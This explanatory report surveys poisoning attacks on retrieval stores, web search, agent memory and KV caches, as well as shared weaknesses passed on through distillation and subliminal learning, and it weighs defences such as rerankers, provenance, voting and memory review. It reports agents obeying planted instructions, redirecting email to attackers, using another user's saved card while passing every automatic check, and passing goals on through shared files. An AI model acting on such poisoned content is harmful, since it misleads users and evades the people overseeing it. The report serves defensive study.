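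However, the main experiment favoured the attacker. About 96% of the passages the system retrieved were planted, so the model rarely received a true answer. Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that such a test measures whether a model will follow a one-sided set of documents, whereas a real system would usually have to weigh a false document against several true ones.

### One false document against several true ones

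Later attacks use a single document for each question. In *CorruptRAG*, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), that document describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current. This discredits the accurate documents before the model compares them. According to Korn, the attack originally succeeded on 95% to 97% of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, depending on the version of the attack.

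In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the idea by inventing a reason for the change, such as newly catalogued studio contracts that corrected a film's cast list. Across three collections and four models, the attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions. But for Natural Questions, the team indexed at most 127 genuine passages alongside 100 false ones, so nearly half the store was false. Success was lowest, at 61% to 63%, in the collection with more than 9,000 genuine passages. The size of the store may not be the reason, but these results are a poor guide to how well the attack would work on a company's store of a million documents.

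Korn tested four system designs on the full store of 2.68 million passages, with one false document per question. All four ran on GPT-5-mini. The plain design searches once and answers from ten passages. The agent decides what to search for and when to stop. In the debate design, ten copies of the model each read one passage and then argue. The recursive design writes code to sort through about 2,600 passages. Korn ran each design on 921 questions, first with a plainly written false document and then with a CorruptRAG one.

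| Design | Correct answers with a clean store | Success of plain false document | Success of CorruptRAG document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The success rates cover only questions where the design answered correctly with a clean store and retrieved the false document from the corrupted one. They therefore measure how well the document swayed the answer, but not how easily the system found it.

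For the plain design, Korn's figures also make it possible to separate how often the system found the false document from how often it then gave the false answer, across all 921 questions. The system found the plain false document 61.5% of the time and gave the false answer in 52.1% of those cases, for an overall success rate of about 32%. It found the CorruptRAG document almost every time and gave the false answer 83% of the time. If CorruptRAG had only made documents easier to find, its success rate would have been about 52%. Being easier to find therefore accounts for 20 points of the 51-point improvement, and the more persuasive wording accounts for the other 31.

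The recursive design did best, but Korn could not tell whether this was because it reasoned more carefully or because one false passage was lost among 2,600. The debate design often detected a contradiction but could not resolve it, and it gave no definite answer to 41% of questions even when the store was clean. Korn's version differed from the original, which may explain part of this weakness. The attacker did not know which design would read the document, so an attack written for the recursive design might do better than 24%.

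The plain false document resembles an outdated policy that nobody removed, so it is a useful test of the honest mistakes a company could make without any attacker. It swayed the plain design about half the time.

### A second check on what the search finds

Many commercial systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results before the main model receives them. The first search compares separately calculated embeddings of the question and each passage, which is fast but crude. A reranker processes the question and a passage together, so it can detect when a passage merely repeats the question and then changes subject.

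Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* that rerankers trained only on ordinary documents still blocked many attacks. Success rates fell from 85.8% to 3.0% for one version of CorruptRAG, from 85.0% to 27.2% for a more fluent version, and from 72.6% to 34.8% for PoisonedRAG. The researchers also attached the question to every candidate passage, so planted texts that already contained it lost their advantage. Accuracy on a clean store rose by four points with one reranker and eight with another, so this defence is useful even without an attack.

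They then designed an attack to get past rerankers. It uses more coherent passages and, if the attacker has a copy of the reranker, changes about 1% of the text to raise its ranking. The attack remained effective with a single document. A reranker is still worth having, but the 3.0% success rate understates the risk because it comes from an attack that was not designed to get past one.

### Who receives the false answer, and for how long

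Unlike a backdoor in a model's weights, which is present in every copy of those weights, a false document affects only people whose assistant searches the store that contains it, and only when they ask a matching question. Zou and colleagues tested 1,000 questions that their attack did not target. The system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. With a version of the attack tuned to the retriever, 0.4% of the answers changed.

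The same planted texts can mislead ten employees or ten thousand who ask about the travel policy, but a false answer about pensions requires more texts. At five texts per question, corrupting 1,000 answers would take 5,000 texts. Some newer attacks avoid the need for separate texts for each question by covering a whole topic. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 of 64 attack papers dealt with attacks on questions or records that the attacker could not list in advance, while only 2 of 56 defence papers dealt with such attacks.

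A false document is harder to notice than the Grok edit because it affects only answers about its subject, and people who ask about other topics get normal answers. But it is easy to remove, unlike poison in a model's weights. Once the operator deletes the document from the store, the next search cannot find it.

Deleting a false document is not enough if somebody has copied its content elsewhere. An employee might paste the assistant's wrong answer into a new manual and upload it, returning the falsehood to the store under a trusted colleague's name. An agent might save the falsehood in its own memory, or a developer might collect the document as training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing a network of pro-Russian websites from a multilingual model's training text for this reason.

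### The web as the largest shared store

An assistant that searches the web depends on a store that almost anyone can write to, and it can fail even without an attacker. For example, Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because its search had found an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many searches and write a long report with sources. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open research agents and found that 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites where users write the content, such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube. The same few pages kept turning up, so one false page could matter even across many searches. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

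An attacker can therefore add a comment to a page that agents already use, without knowing what anyone will ask. To test this safely, the team altered the search results before they reached the agents and left the real websites unchanged. In one example, the team added 12 words praising a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin. The agent described it as "highly recommended" in its report and cited Reddit.

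Adding as few as 13 words of false text to one page's search snippet exposed the agents to it in 57% to 76% of runs. In those runs, 38% to 51% of the agents' reports mentioned the attacker's product. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall rate between 22% and 39%. When the agents read whole Reddit threads, in which the false text made up at most 4% of the words, 30% to 53% of the reports written after exposure still mentioned the product.

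After the team's first results became public, the moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements realised people were already planting such content there, and changed the forum's rules. The researchers then ran 460 questions about risky supplements through their simulation. Altering a single page made the agents recommend a made-up compound in 10% of reports.

Zhang and colleagues could block the attack by excluding all user-written pages, but this made the reports worse because these pages are the best evidence available for many questions about restaurants or products. Detectors that looked for unusual text did not reliably find the false comments. The team could not run the full attack on OpenAI's or Google's research agents without posting false content on the live web. However, 12.1% of the citations in Gemini's reports were to user-written pages, so Gemini is at least exposed.

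### Has the Pravda network changed chatbots' answers?

The best-known suspected case of deliberate web poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites that the French agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. Its roughly 150 domains cover 49 countries and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the AI Incident Database. The sites mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network was probably aimed at AI systems rather than human readers, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

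In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread and reported that they repeated the claims in 33% of answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes is about data that chatbots retrieve. The difference matters because a search company can simply drop a website from its results.

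A smaller study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. In April 2025 its researchers put each of 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. The study criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

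The citation rate varied with the type of prompt. Three of the 13 prompts were about widely debunked claims, and none of the 96 answers to them cited Pravda. The five prompts taken from NewsGuard produced 14 citations in 160 answers, and five others about very specific Pravda stories produced 20 in 160. The researchers conclude that the cause is data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little. For example, if only Pravda has written about an alleged laboratory in Armenia, a search for that laboratory will return Pravda's articles.

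This explanation does not rule out manipulation. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that propagandists can exploit data voids, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states target them. Zou's retrieval condition is easiest to meet in a data void, where a false document has no true ones to compete with. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many such gaps, whether or not its operators are targeting chatbots.

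Pravda's pages have reached some chatbots, mostly Copilot in the smaller study, when users asked about obscure claims. There is little sign that they changed answers to common questions. Thirteen prompts are too few to be conclusive, and the models in both audits are now well over a year old. In a later informal check, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) gave two of NewsGuard's prompts to ChatGPT and Copilot, and both called the claims false. Testing whether the network had also influenced a model's weights would require asking the same questions with web search turned off.

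### Who can write to the store, and who reads it

A company has more control over its own store than anyone has over the web. The simplest measure is to limit who can add or change documents and have a second person approve changes to important ones. Few researchers have worked on protecting the store itself. Xu and colleagues surveyed the research and found 42 papers on attacks that poison the store, but only 4 defence papers that concentrated on its integrity. Most defences try to catch a false document after the search has found it, often by looking for unusual text, but recent attacks produce text that looks normal.

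Provenance helps because it does not depend on how convincing a document is. If the store records who added each passage and when, the system can choose the finance department's own page on expenses over an unsigned note that contradicts it. After an attack, an investigator who finds one false document can also use the record to look up everything else from the same account. Provenance does not help if the attacker has taken over the finance department's account.

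Access rules that separate the store by department or customer usually exist to protect confidential information, but they also limit how many people a false document can reach. In a company with 20 departments of 500 people, a false document in one department's store could mislead 500 employees instead of 10,000. However, a smaller store may contain fewer accurate documents to contradict the false one. Documents that everyone needs, such as the holiday policy, also have to stay in a common store, so that store needs the strictest limits on who can write to it.

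Switching models helps less against a false document than against a backdoor, because different models that search the same store will still retrieve that document. However, Korn cites a benchmark in which systems built on Claude resisted poisoned texts markedly better than others.

### Answering from each passage separately

In a basic retrieval system, the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one false passage can discredit the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately and then combining the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote among the answers.

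Suppose the system retrieves ten passages, two of them planted, and every genuine passage gives the right answer. The right answer wins by 8 votes to 2, however persuasive the planted passages are. If five of the ten are planted, the vote is tied. In Zou's experiment, the system retrieved only five passages, and nearly all were planted. When all five are planted, the false answer wins 5 to 0.

Genuine passages often don't contain the answer, which makes the vote closer. The right answer is guaranteed to win only if its lead over the next most popular answer among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted passages. Suppose three of the eight genuine passages give the right answer, one gives a wrong answer and four give none. The right answer leads by two votes, so two planted passages that support that wrong answer can tie the vote at 3–3.

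Written answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One of the team's methods extracts the keywords from each separate answer and counts each word once per answer, so a planted passage that repeats a false name fifty times adds only one to that name's count. The method keeps the words that enough answers share, then asks the model to write a final answer from those words alone.

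Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct result for 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions when one passage in ten was planted, whatever that passage contained. The guarantee covered only 26% to 38% of questions with short written answers. These are worst-case figures, and the defense did better against actual attacks, which succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with up to 97% against an undefended system. The guarantee covered fewer questions as the number of planted passages grew, and none when five of the ten were planted.

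On short questions with a clean store, most versions of the defense came within a few points of the undefended system's accuracy. Some did slightly better, and the largest loss was seven points. Reading passages in groups of three removed that loss but weakened the guarantee. On biography-writing tasks, scores fell by between 1 and 15 points out of 100. Answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. The method also has trouble with questions that need facts from two different passages, since no single passage contains the answer. The tests used only 50 to 100 questions per task and models that are now old, so a company would have to measure these effects again.

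Voting also counts each passage separately, even if several have the same author. If 150 Pravda domains republish the same story, a search could return five copies, and each would get a vote. The system would need a record of where each passage came from to recognise the copies and count them once.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

When a user reports a wrong answer, the operator needs to find the document that caused it. One method, RAGForensics, asks a language model which of the retrieved passages support the reported answer, so it works only after someone has noticed the mistake.

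Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, try to detect planted text before the user sees the answer. Their method, TRACE, calculates how strongly each word in the retrieved passages influences the model's answer. It raises an alarm if the same influential words appear in several passages, as they would if an attacker had planted five texts that all named Tim Cook. From those words, TRACE identified the false answer about 90% of the time on two collections and more than 70% of the time on a third.

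At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected over 90% of PoisonedRAG attacks on nearly every model. With Llama 3.1, it took about 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 9 seconds for RAGForensics. A more balanced setting detected about 88% of attacks but flagged 13% of clean questions, which is too many for staff to investigate by hand on a busy assistant.

TRACE raises these false alarms because honest documents that agree also repeat the same answer. Chen and colleagues collected 17 cases in which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, and TRACE raised an alarm in 39% of tests on them. It should also miss attacks like CorruptRAG, which use a single false document, because it looks for words that recur in at least three passages. The voting method copes well with one false passage but fails when there are many, so the two methods could usefully work together.

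Neither method identifies the people who have already received the wrong answer. To identify them, the operator has to record which passages went into each reply. An investigator who finds the false document could then use that record to trace everyone whose answer drew on it.

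## Poisoned memory that AI agents keep and reuse

An agent with a memory can itself write false entries into it, whereas someone has to put a false document into a retrieval store. For example, the agent may read a malicious email, save the gist as a fact about its user's work, and keep acting on it long after the email is gone.

### How a false memory forms

An agent usually works in sessions, one for each task. At the start of a session, the memory system searches for entries related to the task and adds them to the model's input. When the session ends, the system writes new entries. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) lists four common forms for these entries: a summary, extracted facts, a useful sequence of actions, or the full text. Many systems also link new entries to older ones, and some rewrite the older ones.

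Poison usually enters memory when the system saves a record of a session, because that record includes whatever the agent read. Summarising the record may remove the poison by chance, but it can also make it more dangerous. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a PDF in which an attacker has placed payment instructions valid until 30 June. If the memory system keeps the payment details but drops the date, the temporary arrangement becomes a standing rule, and in July the agent pays an invoice into an obsolete account. The poison can also multiply, because when an agent obeys a planted instruction, the record of that session may be saved too and later look like a precedent.

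A false entry in a private memory, such as ChatGPT's saved memories, affects one person, while one in a team's memory can affect everyone the team's agents work for. A false entry in a memory shared by all of a service's customers exposes them all. Private memories are not completely isolated, however, because one assistant can read a document that another wrote. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines whether poison can spread between assistants this way.

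### One planted instruction, many later tasks

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how long a single poisoned message can influence an agent. The team, mostly from Microsoft, ran agents through sequences of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. They added the attacker's text only once, to something the agent read in the first task. In the banking tasks, the attacker wanted the agent to transfer $10 to a particular account.

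The team tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. They first used plain attack text, then text that another model had refined for each memory system. The table shows results for the refined text over sequences of 3 to 35 tasks of the same kind.

| Memory system | What it stores | Poison entered memory | Later tasks in which the agent received poison | Later tasks in which it obeyed | Sequences with at least one success |
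|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98% | 93% | 44% | 71% |
| Graphiti | Episodes, entities and relations | 100% | 31% | 9% | 30% |
| Letta | Core memory, conversations and an archive | 96% | 72% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 77% | 72% | 21% | 40% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full episodes | 99% | 93% | 30% | 67% |

The plain text did less well, but it still succeeded at least once in 15% to 46% of sequences, depending on the memory system.

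Poisoned content got into memory easily, so most of the difference between memory systems came later. Graphiti, for example, keeps the text of each session, but its search returns only short facts about how things are related. In one banking run, those facts left out the attacker's instruction even though Graphiti had stored it word for word.

Letta gives the model a small core memory with every task, whatever the task is. In one run, an instruction to send an email entered the core memory after session 1 and was still the first item supplied before session 20. This may explain why Letta's last two figures are so close. If the poison affected a sequence at all, it tended to affect most of the tasks in it.

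In one Memora run, the search returned 12 facts but not the poisoned episode. But Memora also supplies the episodes its facts came from, and one harmless fact came from the poisoned episode. A filter that checked only the initial search results would have missed the attack.

The attack worked less often when the team repeated the test with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation already in memory and different kinds of task mixed together. The agent followed the attacker's instructions in at most 5% of later tasks, and never with Letta. With Memora, however, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences, and one success would be enough for an attacker who needs only a single bank transfer.

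These agents did not share memories between users, so the experiment measured how long poison lasts but not how far it spreads between them. If agents with a shared memory ran 1,000 later tasks, each for a different customer, and the 5% rate held, one planted message would compromise about 50 of those tasks. The rate would probably fall as customers added other entries to the memory.

### Attacks disguised as experience or news

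Earlier attacks often relied on a trigger. AgentPoison, which Chen and co-workers published in 2024, searches for trigger words that, when included in a request, make an agent retrieve poisoned examples. Torres and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because the attacker needs direct access to the memory or the agent.

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) avoided both requirements by using a README file, the documentation that comes with software. When the agent reads the file, it runs the code inside, which builds a memory of 100 ordinary records and 10 harmful ones. The harmful records recommend shortcuts, such as skipping checks on data, and present them as safe methods that have already worked. For 12 everyday requests, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 were harmful, compared with about four if the records had been chosen at random.

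Srivastava and He counted the records the agent retrieved, but not how often it followed the bad advice. The attacker's file also supplied the ordinary records, so the test does not show how well ten harmful records would compete with thousands of genuine ones. The code saved the memory where other users' agents could load it, but the researchers did not test the effect on those users.

In a July 2026 study, Torres and colleagues needed only an email or a calendar invitation to poison an assistant's memory. In their example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The assistant remembers this, and when its user asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. The team tried 16 such scenarios on five memory systems and four models. The assistants stored the poison about 98% of the time, and on average it then altered their behaviour about 60% of the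 time.

When the researchers asked a ChatGPT model to look for attacks, it recognised 85% of the messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. Each assistant had a private memory, so each attack affected only its target. If a team's agents saved such a message in a shared memory, one email could redirect the whole team's correspondence.

### When one user's memory reaches another

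When users share an agent's memory, it can cause errors even without an attacker. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about hospital records. In their example, one user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. When another user asks the same question but means the calendar year, the agent applies the first user's definition without saying so and gives the wrong number.

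This kind of contamination changed the later user's result in 57% to 71% of tests on two hospital databases and a Slack workspace. The researchers chose later tasks that resembled the earlier ones and that the agent could otherwise do correctly. The figures therefore measure how easily contamination happens when two users' needs conflict, not how often they conflict in a normal office. An attacker could exploit the same weakness. In MINJA, an earlier attack the paper describes, one user plants records in a shared memory through ordinary queries, and the agent later uses them for somebody else.

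Passwords are a more serious case. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a shared memory from 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users. The search returned another person's login for 84.7% of the apps an agent needed, but agents used those logins in at most 3 of 60 runs with ordinary searches.

The danger was much greater when the memory lacked the user's own login and presented another person's as the user's. In that case, each of the seven models tested used the wrong login in at least 80% of runs. In one run where the memory named the login's owner, the agent ignored the label and bought earbuds with that person's saved card. The run passed all nine of the task's automatic checks, so a developer who looked only at whether agents finished their work would not have noticed the error.

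These are all laboratory results. Outside the laboratory, some users changed what others received from Bing Chat in 2023, but the chatbot's "evil" persona spread through web search, not through a memory. *MemoryDojo* cites threat reports from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and the security company Socket as warnings that a brief exposure can have a lasting effect on an agent's behaviour through its memory.

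### Separate memories and labels

In So and colleagues' tests, the search stopped returning other people's logins only when each user had a separate memory. But agents with separate memories cannot learn from each other's work. If one employee's agent takes an hour to work out how to file expenses in an awkward system, every other employee's agent may have to do the same. A company could keep logins and preferences private while sharing useful procedures, but MemoryGraft planted harmful procedures, so the shared memory could still be poisoned. Agents may also pass information on outside the memory system. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers disabled the memory interface, some agents passed goals to later agents through shared files.

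Labelling memories with their owner preserves more of the benefit of sharing. When So and colleagues added the owner's name to each login, misuse fell from 92 of 305 runs to 1. However, each model completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory contained only correct logins. A wrong name brought back much of the misuse, so the name should come from the system that authenticates users rather than be inferred by the model.

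Labels are less dependable for preferences. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes agents that received everyone's memories, labelled by user, and were told not to copy other people's preferences but sometimes did. In one case, a user who wanted extra ice ordered a milk tea, and the agent applied the preference of someone who had ordered the same drink hot.

A label also has to record where the information came from. Srivastava and He propose that an agent digitally sign memories of tasks it completed successfully and ignore unsigned ones. That would block records inserted by a README file. But an assistant that reads a false email and saves its claim as a memory would probably sign that memory, unless the system also recorded that the claim came from an outsider.

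### Approval and expiry

Torres and colleagues tested an automatic form of approval. A model scores each proposed memory on seven points, including its source and whether it contains instructions, and a second model checks whether an attacker has manipulated the first. Another check examines memories when the agent retrieves them. Together, these checks cut the attack's average success rate to below 12% with three of the models and to 20% with a small Llama model. In the memory system they examined most closely, the stricter settings usually lowered the agent's accuracy by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the attacks were not designed to get past these checks.

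Rewriting entries to remove personal conventions before they are shared can also reduce contamination. *No Attacker Needed* reports that this cut it from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% in one of the hospital databases. Cleaning the text worked less well where the memory also contained code, which could apply one user's rule to another user's calculation.

If a company has 50 agents that each write 20 shared entries a day, and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each entry, the reviews take more than eight hours a day. The company could reduce this by reviewing only entries that contain instructions, contact details or payment information. Even then, 30 seconds is not long enough to call a colleague and ask whether their address has changed.

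Expiry dates limit how long poison lasts, but they also delete useful memories. A 30-day limit would erase a user's food allergy along with a false address, and a task that runs every day would still give the poison 30 chances to work. In MemoryDojo's longer sequences, the attack faded without any expiry date in four of the five systems, but with Letta the agent obeyed it in about 15% of tasks throughout. Copies of a memory would also have to keep the original entry's date, because a new date would let the poison outlast the limit.

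### Deleting the original can leave its copies

In MemoryDojo's traces of the refined attacks, 37% to 63% of the later tasks that received any poison got at least some of it from copies in entries that the system had created or rewritten after the original attack. Deleting only the original entries would have left that poison in place.

Some copies are no longer recognisable as memories of the original event. An agent may turn its experience into a skill, a saved procedure that it can run again. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites an experiment called SkillJack, in which 80% of attacks that worked through such skills continued after researchers deleted the original poisoned records. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar process, "memory laundering", in which an agent summarises contaminated material and later reuses the summary.

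Deleting every poisoned entry may not restore the right answer. In a case from *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), an agent had to name a button on a web page. A corrupted observation had produced three false memories: the raw evidence, a statement based on it and a short answer. One repair method deleted all three, but the agent still named the wrong button. It named the right one only after repairs that replayed the earlier work, one of which also replaced the false memories with correct versions.

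Agents are not very good at cleaning their own memories. *MemSecBench* covers 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Poison stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases. When the researchers then asked the agents to repair their memories, only 56.1% of the attempts removed the poison and kept all the genuine memories the agent needed.

*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a standard format for memory operations, found that the most effective ways to recover a poisoned memory were using records of its origin and restoring an earlier version. Filtering for suspicious content worked little better than doing nothing. The hardest case was a malicious instruction inside an otherwise genuine memory from a trusted source. No automatic method could remove the instruction and keep the rest, so the system set such entries aside for a person to review.

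Restoring a version saved before the attack removes the original poisoned entry and its copies, but also everything the agents have learned since. If the company with 50 agents discovered the poison after 20 working days, it would lose 20,000 entries. A record of which entries came from which others would let it delete only the poisoned ones and any entries derived from them, but the system would have to keep that record from the start.

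*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, October 2026) found that a misleading argument can keep influencing a language model after the argument's text has been deleted. As a model processes text, it calculates numbers for each token that depend on all the tokens before it. Some systems save these numbers in a KV cache so that the model can reuse them without processing the text again. The attack made a model write a misleading argument followed by a harmless-looking response. The system discarded the argument and its numbers, but the numbers it saved for the response still carried the argument's influence.

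When the model reused those numbers, the attack succeeded on up to 79% of questions identical to the one it was built for, and on 16% to 46% of related questions. A standard detector flagged only 1% of the saved responses. The researchers tested only three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Recalculating the numbers from the response alone made the attack less effective, but it would also lose some of the time that storing them was meant to save. The response still contained the attacker's answer, so an operator would have to find and delete that too.

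## Weaknesses inherited through distillation, and whether using different models helps

A company that doesn't want to depend on one model can use several from different developers. This helps only if the models fail separately, and many of them have been trained on the outputs of the same few models, a practice called distillation. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, an October 2026 paper by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, gives two examples. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained versions of the Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its own R1 model, and other people have trained open models from five developers on text attributed to Claude. The models in each group have different weights and owners, but they learned from the same source.

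### How many attacks break the whole group?

Ordinary security tests measure how often attacks work on one model, or whether an attack made for one model also works on another. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead measure the robustness of a whole pool of models. Their measure, systemic adversarial robustness, is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of the pool, divided by the number of models in it.

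The score is the number of attacks an attacker needs to break every model in a pool, divided by the number of models. In a pool of four, the score is 1/4, or 0.25, if one attack works on every model, and 4/4, or 1, if each attack works on only one. A low score therefore means that the models share weaknesses.

This may not show up at all in individual test scores. If a tester tries four attacks on each of the four models and every model resists three, each model's attack success rate is 25%, whether all four fall to the same attack or each falls to a different one. The systemic score is 0.25 in the first case and 1 in the second.

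Finding the true minimum is impractical for large models, so the researchers approximate it by searching for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, setting those models aside, and repeating the search on the rest. The resulting count can be too high but not too low. If every search found the best possible attack, the count for eight models would be at most 1 + ln 8, or about 3.1, times the true minimum. Real searches miss some attacks, so even this loose bound does not apply to the published figures.

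### Students of the same teacher

The researchers used 100 harmful requests that a model should refuse. Each attack added a string of text to the request, and it succeeded if another model judged the answer harmful. They tested two pools of models, one with six (five Qwen and one Llama) and the other with eight from five developers. They attacked each pool in its original state, after training on text from DeepSeek-R1, and after further training on text from Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average number of attacks needed to break every model, with the systemic score in brackets.

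| Stage | Six models | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 3.258 (0.543) | 5.408 (0.676) |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 3.072 (0.512) | 4.072 (0.509) |
| After further training on Claude outputs | 1.728 (0.288) | 3.824 (0.478) |

Most of the fall came after training on Claude's text for the six models but after training on R1's text for the eight models, so neither teacher was consistently the worse influence. To break half of the six models, an attacker needed about 1.2 attacks at first and almost exactly one at the end.

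These tests compared the same models before and after training but included no models trained on several different teachers, so part of the fall might come from the extra training rather than the common teacher. A test on ten smaller models suggests that the models did not simply become weaker individually. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of that pool fell by 15.0%, while the average model's resistance to attack fell by only 5.3%. In an experiment on 20 programs that recognise handwritten digits, training on one teacher's labels reduced the number of attacks needed with no noticeable change in individual scores.

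The figures also depend on the method of attack, and a better method might break the same pools with fewer attacks. The main method started with suffixes from a model built to generate them, then extended them one token at a time. The researchers saw the same trend with three other methods, though they tried some of these on only 15 to 25 requests. The main method requires the probabilities that each model assigns to possible next tokens. Anyone can calculate these for a downloaded model, but a company that serves its model online can withhold them.

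### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A student model could pick up a weakness by imitating how its teacher answers dangerous questions. In 2025, Cloud and co-workers found that a student can also acquire a trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student had become more likely to say cats.

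Clarke and colleagues used number lists to hide a German-language backdoor, and those lists carried a trait in a similar way. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that Cloud's team also passed traits through computer code and written reasoning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that related traits tend to pass together.

In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, the effect seemed to require a teacher and student that started from the same initial weights. Their theoretical explanation is that giving the teacher a trait moves its weights a small distance from that starting point. Under certain conditions, training a student with the same starting point to imitate any of the teacher's outputs, including numbers, moves the student's weights in a similar direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a compatible account, in which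 the teacher's internal structure turns a fondness for cats into slightly different numbers, and only a student with the same structure turns those numbers back into that fondness.

Later work has weakened the condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small student models under different settings. They counted a transfer when a student preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every student in a comparison group trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

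| Relation between teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Typical increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The figures are median increases, in percentage points, in the probability that the student names the animal. The effect can therefore occur without a common origin, but it is then rare and small.

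Removing suspicious examples from the training data would be difficult because it may not contain any. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones with the same overall frequencies, and 40% to 92% of the effect remained in models of 160 million parameters, compared with 5% to 36% in models of about a billion.

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning too fragile to be a dependable channel. In their tests it worked only with LoRA adapters of a suitable size and disappeared when they trained all of the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A student trained on numbers with Qwen's default prompt in place named the wolf as its favourite animal about 50% of the time with that prompt, but only 13% of the time without any prompt, close to the original model's 9%. Tang and colleagues produced the effect by training all the weights of a small model, so adapters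 are not always necessary. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* found that traits mostly faded or held steady over repeated rounds of distillation.

The risk is therefore greatest for a developer that trains a new model on the outputs of another model with the same origin. Subliminal learning probably explains little of the change in the eight-model pool, whose members came from five developers. Ordinary imitation of the teacher's answers is a more likely cause.

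### Different models, same wrong answers

Models can make the same mistakes even if nobody has attacked them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

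Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But accurate models also agreed more with each other, even when their companies and architectures differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If a question has one especially tempting wrong answer, two good models may both choose it. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for the same correct answer, so accurate models could appear to share more errors than they do.

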